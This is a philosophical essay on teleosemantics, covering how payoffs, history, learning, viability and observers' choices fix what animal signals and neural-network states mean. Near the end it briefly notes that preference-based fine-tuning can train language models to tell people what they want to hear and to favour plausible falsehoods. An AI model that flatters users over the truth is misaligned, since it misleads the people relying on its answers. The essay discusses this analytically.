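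In the hedging game, the state-by-state baseline also changes who counts as a deceiver. Without signals, the receiver's best act is A2, which earns it 0 in S1 and 10 in S2. M1 leads it to choose A3, which earns it 8 in both states. M1 therefore helps the receiver in S1 and harms it in S2, so M1's content shrinks to "S1" and every use of it in S2 is false. In S2, M1 raises the sender's payoff from 2 to 10 and lowers the receiver's from 10 to 8, which counts as deception under Shea and colleagues' own definition.

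Skyrms called this equilibrium deceptive, but Shea and colleagues disagree. They think the sender conveys something true, "S1 or S2", and only withholds which of the two it is. The receiver responds in a way that suits both states reasonably well, and never does something that suits only one of them when the other obtains. Shea and colleagues' description seems better, but it depends on an average baseline, which makes the content sensitive to the bonus. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez argues that theories like Skyrms's also count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

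We could instead compare the response with the average of all the acts available in the same state. The bonus doesn't affect this comparison, and the results are plausible in both games. M1 means "S1 or S2" in both, although S2 has a weight of only 0.14 in the game with two signals, and M2 keeps its content. But the answer now depends on which acts we include. Suppose we add "jump into the heron's beak" to the frog's options, with a payoff of −100 in every state. The average when there is a pellet falls to −34. Snapping at the pellet earns −2, so it counts as a success, and pellets become part of what the signal means. The meaning of a frog's signal surely shouldn't depend on a disastrous act that no frog would perform. We might count only acts that the animal could reasonably have performed instead, but then we need a principled way of choosing them.

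### Hoffman's claim that selection favours payoffs over truth

In all these examples, we changed the payoffs and recalculated the content while the sender kept using its signals in the same way. But over many generations, payoffs also affect which signals an animal has. The psychologist Donald Hoffman argues that selection tunes perception to payoffs rather than truth. One of his examples is a jewel beetle whose males try to mate with a type of brown Australian beer bottle, apparently because the shiny glass resembles a female's wing cases.

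Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, sets out the model behind Hoffman's argument. An animal has to choose one of three pieces of fruit. Each has a colour, represented as a number between 0 and 1, and a nutritional value. The animal's visual system assigns each fruit one of four signals, because it can't pass on the exact colour. The signals have a fixed ranking, and the animal takes the fruit with the highest-ranked signal, choosing at random if there is a tie.

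Hoffman calls an assignment of signals truthful if it preserves the order of the colours, so that a fruit with a higher-ranked signal always has a higher colour value than one with a lower-ranked signal. If nutritional value rises steadily with colour value, the best possible assignment is truthful and gives the animal an average payoff of 0.74.

Bananas go from green to yellow to black, and the yellow ones are the most nutritious. The best truthful assignment earns only 0.48, because its top signal has to cover the yellow bananas and everything beyond them, so the animal may choose a black banana over a greenish one that would have fed it better. The animal earns 0.67 if it uses the top signal for a narrow band of colours around peak nutrition and each of the other signals for a pair of bands, one on either side. The second signal then covers both slightly underripe and slightly overripe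 bananas. Hoffman calls this an *interface* strategy, by analogy with a computer desktop, where the icons are useful but don't show where the files are on the disk.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception (2020)* generalises the argument by proving that a strategy of maximising expected fitness, without trying to estimate the true state of the world, consistently does better than one that tries to estimate it. The vervets help to show why this could be so. If only one eagle call in 100 is genuine, a monkey that acted on the most likely state would conclude that there was no eagle and wouldn't look up, while a monkey that weighed the payoffs would. But the second monkey still uses information about eagles, because it relies on their being more likely when there is a call. It uses that information better than the first monkey does.

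Hoffman also doesn't use "truthful" to mean that a signal's success condition holds. The second signal in the banana model isn't truthful in Hoffman's sense, because it doesn't preserve the order of the colours. But on the above-baseline reading it could mean something like "fairly nutritious", which would be true of a slightly overripe banana. Martínez accepts that an animal could track truths about usefulness like this one. The dispute is about whether its signals also track features of the world that don't depend on the animal's needs, and it resembles the dispute over whether the frog's signal means "food" or "fly".

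### Martínez's beetles

Martínez replies that the model works only because one cue is enough to determine what the animal should do. Many bark beetles use both the smell of a tree and the colour of its bark to decide whether to settle in it, and neither is a good guide alone. In Martínez's version of the model, the smell varies from 0 to 1. The best trees have a smell of about 0.2 if the bark is dark and about 0.8 if it is light, and the two colours are equally common. The sender passes on only the smell, but the receiver also knows the bark's colour from another sense.

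An interface strategy tuned to light bark does badly when the bark is dark, and earns about 0.40 on average. A strategy that gives the top signal to smells near 0.2 and near 0.8 earns 0.44, because it often sends the beetle to a tree with the wrong smell for its bark. A truthful strategy ranks the smells from weak to strong, and the receiver chooses the lowest-ranked signal if the bark is dark and the highest-ranked if it is light. This strategy earns 0.66. Martínez finds that the truthful strategy wins when the ideal smells for the two kinds of bark are more than about 0.15 apart.

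This is a good answer to the claim that selection always favours interfaces, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the truthful strategy's receiver takes account of the bark, whereas the interface strategies' receiver always prefers the same signal. Suppose we use one signal for smells close to 0.2, another for the rest of the lower half of the scale, and two more in the same way around 0.8. This doesn't preserve the order of the smells, because the second signal covers some that are weaker than 0.2 and some that are stronger. But by a rough calculation, a receiver that can rank the signals differently for dark and light bark gets an average payoff of about 0.65, almost as high as the truthful strategy's. So most of the truthful strategy's advantage seems to come from giving the two ideal smells different signals and letting the receiver use what it knows about the bark, and much less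 of it from preserving the order.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, reach a similar conclusion by giving the animal several goals. They imagine a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or too fresh, so a frog that only laid eggs could use the same signal for both. But suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water. When it is hungry, it needs to tell the fresh pools from the very salty ones. If its perception can't change each time its goal does, it needs signals that serve both purposes.

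Berke and colleagues tested this idea by simulating evolution. As they increased the number of independent goals, the difference between interface strategies and truthful ones disappeared, and the fittest perceptual systems could be ones that represented the world as it is. Averaging the goals into a single payoff wouldn't restore Hoffman's result, because a hungry frog needs to know what a pool is worth for feeding, and it can't work that out from the pool's average worth across everything a frog might do.

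Hoffman and Singh had considered animals with several goals but saw no reason to expect that these would make perception more truthful. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a result that explains when they do. The proof assumes that an animal uses the same signals for all its tasks and that only its responses can change. The cost of using one signal for two states, w₁ and w₂, then depends on how common they are and on

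σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average, over all tasks, of [payoff in w₁ − payoff in w₂]²

If the squared difference between two states' payoffs, averaged over the animal's activities, is zero, the animal loses nothing by treating the states alike. Suppose a very fresh pool and a very salty one are both worth 0 to a frog for laying eggs, but for feeding the fresh pool is worth 6 and the salty one 0. If the frog only lays eggs, the average is zero. If it lays eggs and feeds equally often, the average is (0 + 36)/2 = 18, so selection favours separate signals.

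Dalla Riva calls perception *ecologically veridical* if it preserves exactly the distinctions that the animal's tasks require. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task. An animal that takes on more kinds of task needs at least as many distinctions as before, although it may not have enough signals to make them all. The unordered signals did so well for the beetles because beetles have little need to distinguish smells of 0.1 and 0.3, which are equally good when the bark is dark and almost equally useless when it is light.

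The beetle example also shows how payoffs can give a signal a content that isn't about payoffs. Under the truthful strategy, the top signal makes a beetle choose a tree with light bark and avoid one with dark bark. "Good tree" would explain the first response but not the second. Both responses succeed because the tree has a strong smell, so if we work back from success, that is what the signal means. This is much like Whyte's method of comparing the different actions that a belief could lead to. The method doesn't help with the simplified frog, which does only one thing with its signal.

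## What sets the purpose: history, present structure or the observer

The frog's signal meant "fly" when we counted calories and "fly without the parasite" when we counted offspring, and neither the frog's behaviour nor the arithmetic determines which we should count. Most defenders of teleosemantics say that the answer depends on history, because selected-effect functions depend on what earlier traits of the same kind did. Other philosophers look at how the animal is put together now, or say that whoever interprets the animal has to choose.

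### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that forms in a swamp by chance and matches Davidson atom for atom. Swampman can walk and talk, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On a selected-effect theory, its heart therefore doesn't have the function of pumping blood, and its brain states have no content, so it isn't thinking about anything even when it speaks.

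Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls Swampman the "scariest threat" to theories that base content on history, and also mentions other objections. One is that we often can't know the relevant history. To find out whether the frog's signal covers infected flies, for example, we would have to know how such flies affected the fertility of frogs that died long ago. Another is that content would explain nothing about behaviour, since Davidson and Swampman would behave identically even though only Davidson would have thoughts.

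Papineau replies that a theory of content doesn't have to cover every case we can imagine. Abram Demski reports in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* that Papineau compares teleosemantics to the claim that water is H2O. We can imagine a different chemical that behaves just like water, but this gives us no reason to doubt that water is H2O. Similarly, teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, where nothing like Swampman exists.

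This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that imagining Swampman refutes the theory. But it assumes that content, like water, has a hidden nature that could be missing even when all the signs we normally use to identify it are present. If another liquid filled the rivers, we could give it a different name without losing anything, but we would lose the most natural explanation of why Swampman reached for a door handle if we refused to say that it believed there was a door in front of it. Papineau could say that Swampman only behaves *as if* it had beliefs, but then it is hard to see what real beliefs add to the explanation.

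Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, raise less fanciful cases. They object that it is unclear how to apply teleosemantics to synthetic organisms or to protocells, which are simple cell-like systems. Papineau's reply doesn't cover these cases, because they aren't merely imaginable. A synthetic organism might get its functions from its designer's intentions, but a protocell that nobody designed and that doesn't reproduce has no such source.

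### Learning and persistence as sources of purpose

Demski suggests that even on a historical theory, Swampman's thoughts could be meaningless when they first appear but soon acquire meaning, as its brain corrects them while it looks around.

Shea bases content on *task functions*. For an outcome to be a task function, the system must produce it robustly, meaning from many starting points and despite disturbances. Some process must also have stabilised the outcome, so that the system produces it now because it produced it in the past. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the system itself in existence.

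By this definition, Swampman's heart could acquire the function of pumping once pumping had kept Swampman alive long enough for the heart to continue pumping. Swampman's way of reaching for door handles could acquire a function once a few misses had corrected it. Swampman would still have no functions or thoughts at the instant it formed, but that is easier to accept than a lifetime without any.

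Shea also gives a reason for caring about history that doesn't depend on Swampman. A good way to produce an outcome robustly is to track the relevant conditions with internal states and act on those states. Natural selection and learning stabilise useful outcomes, so they tend to create systems that work this way. Stabilisation, robustness and states that track the world therefore usually occur together, which is why explaining behaviour by what an animal represents is so useful. On this view, Swampman is a rare, accidental exception to a real pattern.

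Christie, Brusse and colleagues object that, except in the simplest cases, selected effects don't explain why a trait exists. For example, some red-headed finches fight for nesting holes, and how common these aggressive birds are depends on what they lose by fighting one another as well as on the holes they win. Saying that aggression exists because it wins nesting holes therefore leaves out half the explanation. Shea accepts this but replies that a theory of content needs only the half about success. This seems right, since we can work out when attacking benefited the finches without knowing why there are as many red-headed ones as there are.

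But a wider history can supply more than one purpose function. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for water containing a sweetener with no calories. Learning stabilised the pressing because the water tasted sweet, so by that standard the pressing succeeds whenever sweet water comes out. If we score it by survival or offspring, it may never succeed. Shea's theory is openly pluralist and can accept both standards, but we still have to say which one gives the rat's inner state its content on a particular occasion.

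### What a trait would do

In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) raises an objection to historical accounts of function that doesn't depend on Swampman. If a heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, we need to know which earlier things were hearts. Identifying them by their function of pumping blood would mean using functions to explain functions. A defender might answer that hearts can be grouped by descent, whatever they do, but Nanay holds that no other way of identifying them works.

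Nanay therefore defines a trait's function by what the trait *would* do for its bearer, without mentioning any other animal. Roughly, a trait has the function F if doing F would contribute to the animal's inclusive fitness, which includes its effects on the reproduction of relatives. More exactly, we compare non-actual situations in which the trait does F. The trait has the function F if some fairly similar situation in which doing F contributes to fitness is closer to the actual situation than any in which it doesn't. Philosophers call this a *modal* theory because it concerns what is possible.

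On this account, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help. Killing predators by wiggling isn't a function of a person's ears, although it would be extremely useful, because any situation in which it happened would be too unlike the actual one. Nanay excludes the actual situation itself because otherwise every lucky benefit would count as a function.

On this theory, Swampman's heart is for pumping because pumping would keep Swampman alive. But Nanay applies the theory only to pragmatic representations, the states that guide movement. So Swampman can represent where the door handle is, but the theory doesn't give it the beliefs about the swamp or desires for coffee that most people wanted it to have.

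Nanay considers someone who catches a hand grenade. The state that guides the person's hand correctly represents the grenade's position and the catch succeeds, but the person dies. Nanay answers that the same information would have helped in some nearby situation, such as one where the person used it to duck. This answer doesn't fit the definition very well, because a situation where the person catches the grenade an inch further to the left and still dies seems closer to the actual one than any where they duck.

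Nanay could exclude that situation, because on the modal theory the explanatory context determines which situations count as relatively close. But then a trait's function depends partly on the interests of the person explaining it. Hundertmark notes that this is awkward for a theory meant to explain how mental states can be about anything, since an interest is itself about something. The modal theory may also depend on history, because who counts as a relative depends on ancestry.

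### Hundertmark's dilemma

Timothy Schroeder bases purpose on feedback. When the human body gets too hot, it detects this and cools itself. Schroeder holds that a system that regulates itself in this way gives functions to whatever it regulates, however the system originated. On this view, a state in a toad's brain represents prey if the toad's visual system regulates the state so that it occurs together with prey, and would change the state if the two stopped occurring together.

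Hundertmark argues that theories like Nanay's and Schroeder's all face a dilemma, because they rely on what parts of the brain are *disposed* to do. What something is disposed to do depends on which of its circumstances we count. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, even though it won't dissolve in water, because we ignore the wrapping. A knight in armour isn't vulnerable, though he would be without it, because we count the armour. These theories have to decide whether to count an animal's body and surroundings when they ask what parts of its brain are disposed to do.

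If an animal's current surroundings help determine what its internal states represent, the animal loses mental content too easily. A blindfold stops the visual system from correcting its states, so on Schroeder's theory those states would represent nothing. But people can have visual hallucinations and imagery in complete darkness. On Nanay's theory, an animal in a sheltered enclosure whose keepers control its breeding would have no pragmatic representations, because nothing it does affects its fitness. Nanay uses these representations to distinguish actions from mere movements, so the animal would be unable to act.

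If we don't count them, we have to say which conditions we do count, and these would have to include things such as working eyes and muscles and enough light. Hundertmark argues that these are the conditions in which the whole animal works as designed, and that in biology design comes from selection. The theory then depends on history and has the same problem with Swampman as the theories it was meant to replace.

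The blindfold and enclosure cases are hard to answer. The claim that standard conditions must be historical is less secure, because Hundertmark only argues that this is the most plausible way to define them. But the other definitions aren't promising. Perry's "normal circumstances" needed the same kind of definition, and Millikan's mouse example shows why average conditions and ideal conditions don't work. Hundertmark thinks the best reply is to base functions on what traits of a *type* are disposed to do, so that one blindfolded toad doesn't matter. We would then need to say what type of thing Swampman's heart is, which is the question Nanay was trying to avoid.

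### Looking optimised

Demski holds that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect. A map and a city carry information about each other, but only the map is about the other, because someone adjusted it to fit the city. The optimiser can also be a community. Someone who lies that the sun is green today isn't trying to match their words to the sun, but the words keep their meaning because other speakers work to keep words meaningful. If Demski says "wire" and means a hose, two optimisers disagree. Demski is using the word to reflect hoses, while other English speakers, who are more powerful as a group, correct anyone who does. Demski accepts both descriptions, so Demski can mean a hose by "wire" even though the word itself doesn't mean that.

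"Has been optimised" can mean two things. Something is *historically* optimised if an optimiser shaped it. It is *structurally* optimised if we can predict it well by supposing that it scores highly on some objective, as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by supposing that they are good ones. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised, because we could predict a lot about them by supposing that they fit the world, but they aren't historically optimised, at least when he first appears.

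If structure is enough, Swampman can think, but a chance arrangement of gas can also mean something. The universe contains so much gas that some of it will probably spell out "1+1=2" somewhere for a moment. That message is true and looks as if someone had written it, so it would mean that one plus one is two. One objection is that assuming gas is optimised for truth is a terrible way to predict what it does. Demski replies that the assumption works very well for this patch of gas at this moment, and that we ought to be able to consider things individually, though Demski isn't certain of this. Swampman and the message are both improbable accidents that look optimised, so Demski thinks we can choose whether to count such cases as meaningful.

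A reader replying to Demski suggests a way to distinguish the gas from Swampman. No mechanism in the gas produces the message for another mechanism to use, whereas Swampman has a complete visual system that passes signals to a complete motor system. This fits the view that a representation needs a sender and a receiver, and it seems a better reason to separate the two cases than any difference in how improbable they are. As the reader admits, though, it may not settle what Swampman's signals mean. Without a history to show which receiver a signal was for, several receivers might fit equally well.

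John Wentworth suggests a more exact test of whether something looks optimised in a conversation published as Ramana, Steve and John's *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*. Consider all the computer programs that would print out a full description of a thing. Sometimes the shortest of them has the form

find the x that maximises objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

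If a program of this form is much shorter than any other kind, the thing is well described as optimised for that objective.

Steve imagines spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a solid ball. Suppose that listing the shapes one at a time takes 20,000 bits. Where two pieces meet, the list describes the shared surface twice, once for each piece. A program that described each shared surface once, and specified that the pieces fit as tightly as possible, might need only 11,000 bits (the figures are invented). The 9,000-bit saving means, roughly, that the pile is 2^9,000 times more probable if something optimised the pieces to fit than if their shapes were random. The purpose belongs to the pile, not to any single piece, and a pile that washed up by chance would have it too. As the pieces drift apart, a program needs more bits to specify their positions, and the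 purpose gradually fades.

Steve objects that things with no purpose, such as rocks, also have short descriptions. Wentworth adds that even the basic laws of physics can be written as a rule for maximising something, so every object would have at least that purpose. Wentworth therefore proposes counting only the *further* bits an objective saves for someone who already knows the physics. This makes purpose depend on what the describer already knows, although once that knowledge is fixed, how much a given objective saves is a matter of fact. Ramana welcomes this dependence, because people with different knowledge do seem to see different purposes in the same hammer.

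In the frog example, the signal's meaning still depends a lot on what we choose to describe. If we describe only the frog's snapping, "maximises calories" and "maximises offspring" predict the same behaviour, and the calorie version is probably shorter because it doesn't need to mention parasites. If we describe the whole frog, including its ovaries and its mating call, "maximises offspring" will probably save far more bits than "maximises calories". The signal would then mean "fly" if we describe only the snapping, but "fly without the parasite" if we describe the whole frog.

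### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure of meaning that did not depend on an animal's past or on goals assigned by a scientist. They count information as meaningful for a system if it helps the system keep existing. They call this *semantic information* and define it for any physical system, such as a bacterium or a rock.

The *viability function* scores how well a system is keeping itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy,

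V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at some later time. V is highest when the system is certain to be in one particular state, and falls as the probability spreads over more states. The number of ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium is about 2^46,000,000 times the number of ways that make a living one. If the probability were spread widely, the bacterium would almost certainly be dead. The converse doesn't hold, because something can have low entropy without being alive, and V would not fall if a human turned into a rhinoceros.

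The test is to scramble the information a system has about its surroundings and see whether V drops. If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year, so their correlations with their original fields weren't helping them last. If we move hurricanes to other places with warm water and cool air, they last about as long as before. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to different forests, many will starve, because they relied on knowing where the food was.

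To find out *which* information matters, we scramble only part of it. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's models, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can eat any food that is at most one place away. Then:

1. Group some of the places together, so that the agent can't tell which place in a group has the food.
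2. Run the model and check whether the agent's viability is unchanged.
3. Among the groupings that leave it unchanged, choose the one that preserves the least information.

Here the best grouping puts the three middle places together, because the agent can reach food in any of them without moving. This grouping preserves 1.37 bits, the semantic information, and the other 0.95 bits are meaningless to the agent. A state's *semantic content* is the probability of each environment given that state, after this scrambling. A state that originally indicated the second place now has the content "second, third or fourth place, with equal probability".

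This is much like Dalla Riva's result that perception needs to preserve only the distinctions an animal's tasks require, but it can assign a different content than working back from success does. A mutant bacterium might detect food and swim away from it. Scrambling its information would make it live longer, so the information has negative value. The information still counts as semantic because it affects survival, and the content of the bacterium's state is where the food really is. Working back from success, we would say the state means that the food is in the opposite direction, and is false. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure identifies the information that matters to a system, but it has the same trouble with error as Skyrms's informational content, because the content is again a list of probabilities for states of the world.

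### The forager's threshold

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager. It moves at a constant speed, burns fuel and dies when the fuel runs out. It can detect food within a distance R and collect it within a smaller distance r. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and keeps going in a straight line. Here the viability function is the forager's expected lifetime.

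Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor, so that the forager set off at a random angle to the true direction. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. Small errors made almost no difference to the forager's lifetime, but beyond a point they call the *semantic threshold*, it fell sharply.

The reason is geometrical. A forager that sets off at a slightly wrong angle will still pass close enough to collect the food. It starts to miss food at the edge of its range when the error can exceed the angle whose sine is r/R. The information it needs from each detection is therefore

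log₂ [π / arcsin(r/R)]

bits. If it can detect food twice as far away as it can collect it, the largest harmless error is 30 degrees to either side, and it needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Any further precision is almost wasted, although it saves the forager a slight detour. The threshold stayed in the same place when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed, its way of searching, or the statistic they used to summarise its lifetime.

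The threshold's stability suggests that the choice of purpose function sometimes matters little. Any score that depended mainly on how much food the forager collected would probably give the same threshold, because the forager starts to miss food at that point. The choice mattered for the frog's signal because an infected fly had a different value when scored by calories than when scored by offspring.

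### Who chooses the viability function

Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise other approaches for relying on goals that a scientist has assigned to a system, but they admit that their own viability function is also "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". They give three reasons for thinking this is less serious in their case. First, a viability function applies to every physical system, whereas most goals apply to only a few. Second, an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve its other goals. Third, scientists may one day be able to derive the function from the dynamics of the system and its environment.

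Later papers describe the function differently. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", meaning it comes from within the system. In *The Physics of Life* (2025), Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, call it an emergent property of the dynamics and deny that anyone imposes it from outside.

The earlier description seems more accurate. The forager's lifetime depends only on the forager and its surroundings, but nothing in the forager makes lifetime the thing to measure. Sowinski and colleagues call lifetime an "obvious choice" among several ways to measure viability. Bartlett and colleagues mention both resisting the drift towards equilibrium and avoiding a death-like state, and if these conflict, someone has to choose between them.

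The choice can also conflict with what biologists would say. Pacific salmon return to the river where they hatched, then spawn and die. If a salmon that lost its way would live longer, the information that guides it home has a negative viability value, even though the journey is the main success of its life when measured by offspring.

The scientist also chooses where the system ends and its environment begins, how the two are initially distributed and how long to wait before measuring V. If we measure the hoarding birds' viability after an hour, their knowledge of where the food is will seem worthless, because none will have had time to starve. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making the choices that yield the most semantic information. That would be a principled rule, but it wouldn't determine the viability function.

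### Many goals for the same behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that the observer helps set a system's purpose. In his view, taking the *intentional stance* means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals, and there may be no deeper fact about what its goals really are. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express part of this idea mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*.

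McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who knows a system's *policy*, a complete description of exactly how it would behave in response to any series of inputs. The theorist invents an environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, the environment also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system can't see. The researchers call the environment together with this signal a *teleo-environment*. It represents what the system supposedly believes about the world and what it is supposedly trying to achieve. The theorist may attribute the teleo-environment to the system if the system's policy is *optimal* for it, meaning that no other policy gives a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

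Suppose a robot sees a lamp light up once, on its left or its right, and its policy is to roll towards the lamp. This policy is optimal for all of the following invented bundles.

| What the robot believes | What it wants | Chance of success if it rolls towards the lamp | Chance if it rolls away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food is on the lit side 9 times in 10, otherwise on the dark side | To reach the food | 0.9 | 0.1 |
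| Food is on the dark side 9 times in 10, otherwise on the lit side | To avoid the food | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A predator is on the dark side 6 times in 10, otherwise on the lit side | To avoid the predator | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The lamp is on one side | To roll towards the lamp | 1 | 0 |

If we infer meaning from success, the state that sends the robot left means "food on the left" in the top row and "no food on the left" in the row below. In the other two rows it means "no predator on the left" and "lamp on the left". We can't tell from the robot's behaviour which meaning is right, because it behaves the same way in every row.

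Each of these bundles singles out one policy, because a robot that behaved in any other way would be less likely to succeed. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some bundle exactly when it is *deterministic*, meaning that it involves no randomness. A robot that rolled towards the lamp 70 per cent of the time would succeed with a probability of 0.66 in the top row, which is worse than always rolling towards it. Its policy could be optimal only if both directions were equally good, and then always going in one direction would be optimal too. Conversely, any deterministic policy is the only optimal one for a bundle like the bottom row, in which the system fails if it departs from that policy.

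The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which contains the proofs, describes an exception for systems with limited abilities, based on a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether they have already passed one. If they always turn off, they take the first exit, and if they never turn off, they miss both. If they toss a coin at each exit, they have a 1 in 4 chance of taking the second. This random policy is the only optimal one for a driver without a memory.

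The goal we attribute to a system also affects the beliefs we attribute to it. Suppose a system may have succeeded at the first step without being able to tell. If it did, which happens 9 times in 10, it is now in place X, where only action A would bring another success. If it didn't, it is in place Y, where only action B would bring success. It needs to succeed only once, so what it does in X no longer matters and it should choose B. McGregor and colleagues show that we can describe it as having updated its beliefs on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet, which makes it certain that it is in Y. That belief is false 9 times in 10, rather like the vervets' eagle call. But the same behaviour also fits a description in which the system correctly thinks it is probably in X and knows that nothing more can be achieved there.

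McGregor and colleagues regard the variety of permissible bundles as a strength, since it captures the idea that there can be several ways to take the intentional stance. They recognise that some bundles are more useful than others, and that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which. Wentworth's test would help with complicated behaviour. Describing a bundle in which the system must behave exactly as it does means listing all its behaviour, which saves no bits. The test wouldn't help with the robot, because wanting food that is probably on the lit side takes about as many words to describe as avoiding food that is probably on the dark side.

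To choose between those two, we would have to find out where the food was and what reaching it did for the robot. McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave the real environment out of their framework. If an animal moved towards light, we could study what its ancestors found there and whether it helped them survive. If the robot had formed by chance in a swamp, it would have no ancestors to study, and we would have to choose a standard ourselves, such as how long it kept running.

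## Neural networks, where a training loss takes the place of fitness

Engineers who train a neural network have to write down a standard of success, so we don't need to reconstruct one from the lives of its ancestors. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. During training, a program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. This error is the *loss*. The program then changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this with new examples. Engineers call this method *gradient descent*.

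Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the training loss can take the place of fitness in teleosemantics. They discuss large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word. Just as a heart's function is the effect that natural selection favoured, the function of an arrangement of weights is whatever it did that helped lower the loss.

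The signals are the *activations*, not the weights. Activations are temporary numbers that each layer passes to the next while the network processes a text. Most texts are new to the network, so many activations are new too. These new activations would get their content from the functions of the weights that produce and use them, much as a new bee dance gets its content from a rule.

### Whether training is enough like selection

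Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in a direction calculated to reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This seems right, since a selected-effect function depends on why a trait was kept, not on how it first arose.

Training also usually modifies a single network, with no population and no offspring. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs neither. It is enough that some states last longer than others and that later changes build on earlier ones. A lock with 23 letter wheels can meet both conditions without reproducing. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10^25 years to hit a particular phrase, but someone who left each wheel alone once it showed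 the right letter would need about ten minutes. Arthur counts neural networks as an example of this kind of selection. But lasting isn't enough to give a state a function. In the simplest kind of gradient descent, a weight that never affects the loss also lasts, because it keeps its starting value.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) point out that a theory that bases content solely on evolutionary history has trouble with language models, which didn't evolve. They respond with Shea's theory, in which learning can also supply functions, as it might for Swampman. Few defenders of teleosemantics should object, because they already needed learning to explain human beliefs that no ancestor had.

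### A loan program whose "yes" changes its meaning

If the loss takes the place of fitness, changing the loss should change what a network's signals mean. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program that approves loans. At first its programmers score it by whether borrowers repay, and its "yes" means that a loan is safe from default. Then they switch to scoring it by how much money its mistakes cost the bank.

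In an invented example, 5 of every 100 loans the old program approved ended in default, 3 of them at great cost. Of every 100 the new program approved, 9 ended in default, 1 of them at great cost. The new program is less accurate than the old one if "yes" still means "safe from default", but more accurate if it now means "safe from costly default". Cappelen and Dever favour the second description.

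They are more doubtful about inferring the content directly from the score. If the programmers now score the program by the bank's overall finances, we could say that "yes" means "this loan will improve the bank's finances". But if a human adviser gave that answer when asked what they look for in an application, we would think they were avoiding the question. They must look for some other property, because loans with that property help the bank. Interpreting "yes" this way repeats the mistake of taking every animal signal to mean "something that increases fitness". The loss sets the standard for the whole network, and we still have to work out what each internal state contributes.

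Cappelen and Dever also worry about a program that can revise its own scoring. We could describe the content of its verdicts in terms of the standard it uses to choose a score, but it might revise that standard too, and each move to a higher-level standard makes the content more abstract.

### Probable words and true answers

Engineers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model takes part of a text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the actual next word, whether or not the text was true. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the model further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores then guide the language model's training.

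*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an argument that a language model's internal states can't be beliefs. On this argument, the states are correct to the extent that they help the model match its training data, so truth isn't their standard of correctness, even if they represent the world.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reaches a similar conclusion about the overall task of models that have only been pre-trained, but not about fine-tuned ones. Following Shea, Williams looks at which outcomes stabilised the model's behaviour. Pre-training stabilises probable continuations. But if fine-tuning uses people's ratings of honesty and helpfulness, false answers tend to disappear because they are false, so giving true answers can become part of the model's task.

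Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody has retrained the model. It goes on answering "Warsaw". This is now a failure if its task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write. It also matters *which* text we mean, as we can see by adding a later stage at which everyone has heard:

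| Standard of success | "Warsaw" before the move | After the move, before the news spreads | After people start writing "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the training text | Success | Success | Success |
| Match what people write now | Success | Success | Failure |
| Name the capital | Success | Failure | Failure |

Writing down the loss doesn't completely settle the purpose. The formula compares a prediction with a word, but we still have to decide whether the standard is the text the engineers collected or human writing in general.

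Fine-tuning has a similar gap. An answer gets a high score if the second network predicts that people will like it, and people may like a plausible falsehood. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this stage as training models "to tell people what they want to hear". Truth, apparent truth and a high predicted rating usually occurred together, so several conditions again explain the same success. Williams is probably right that truth is one of these conditions, but it needn't be the only one.

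### One internal structure under two losses

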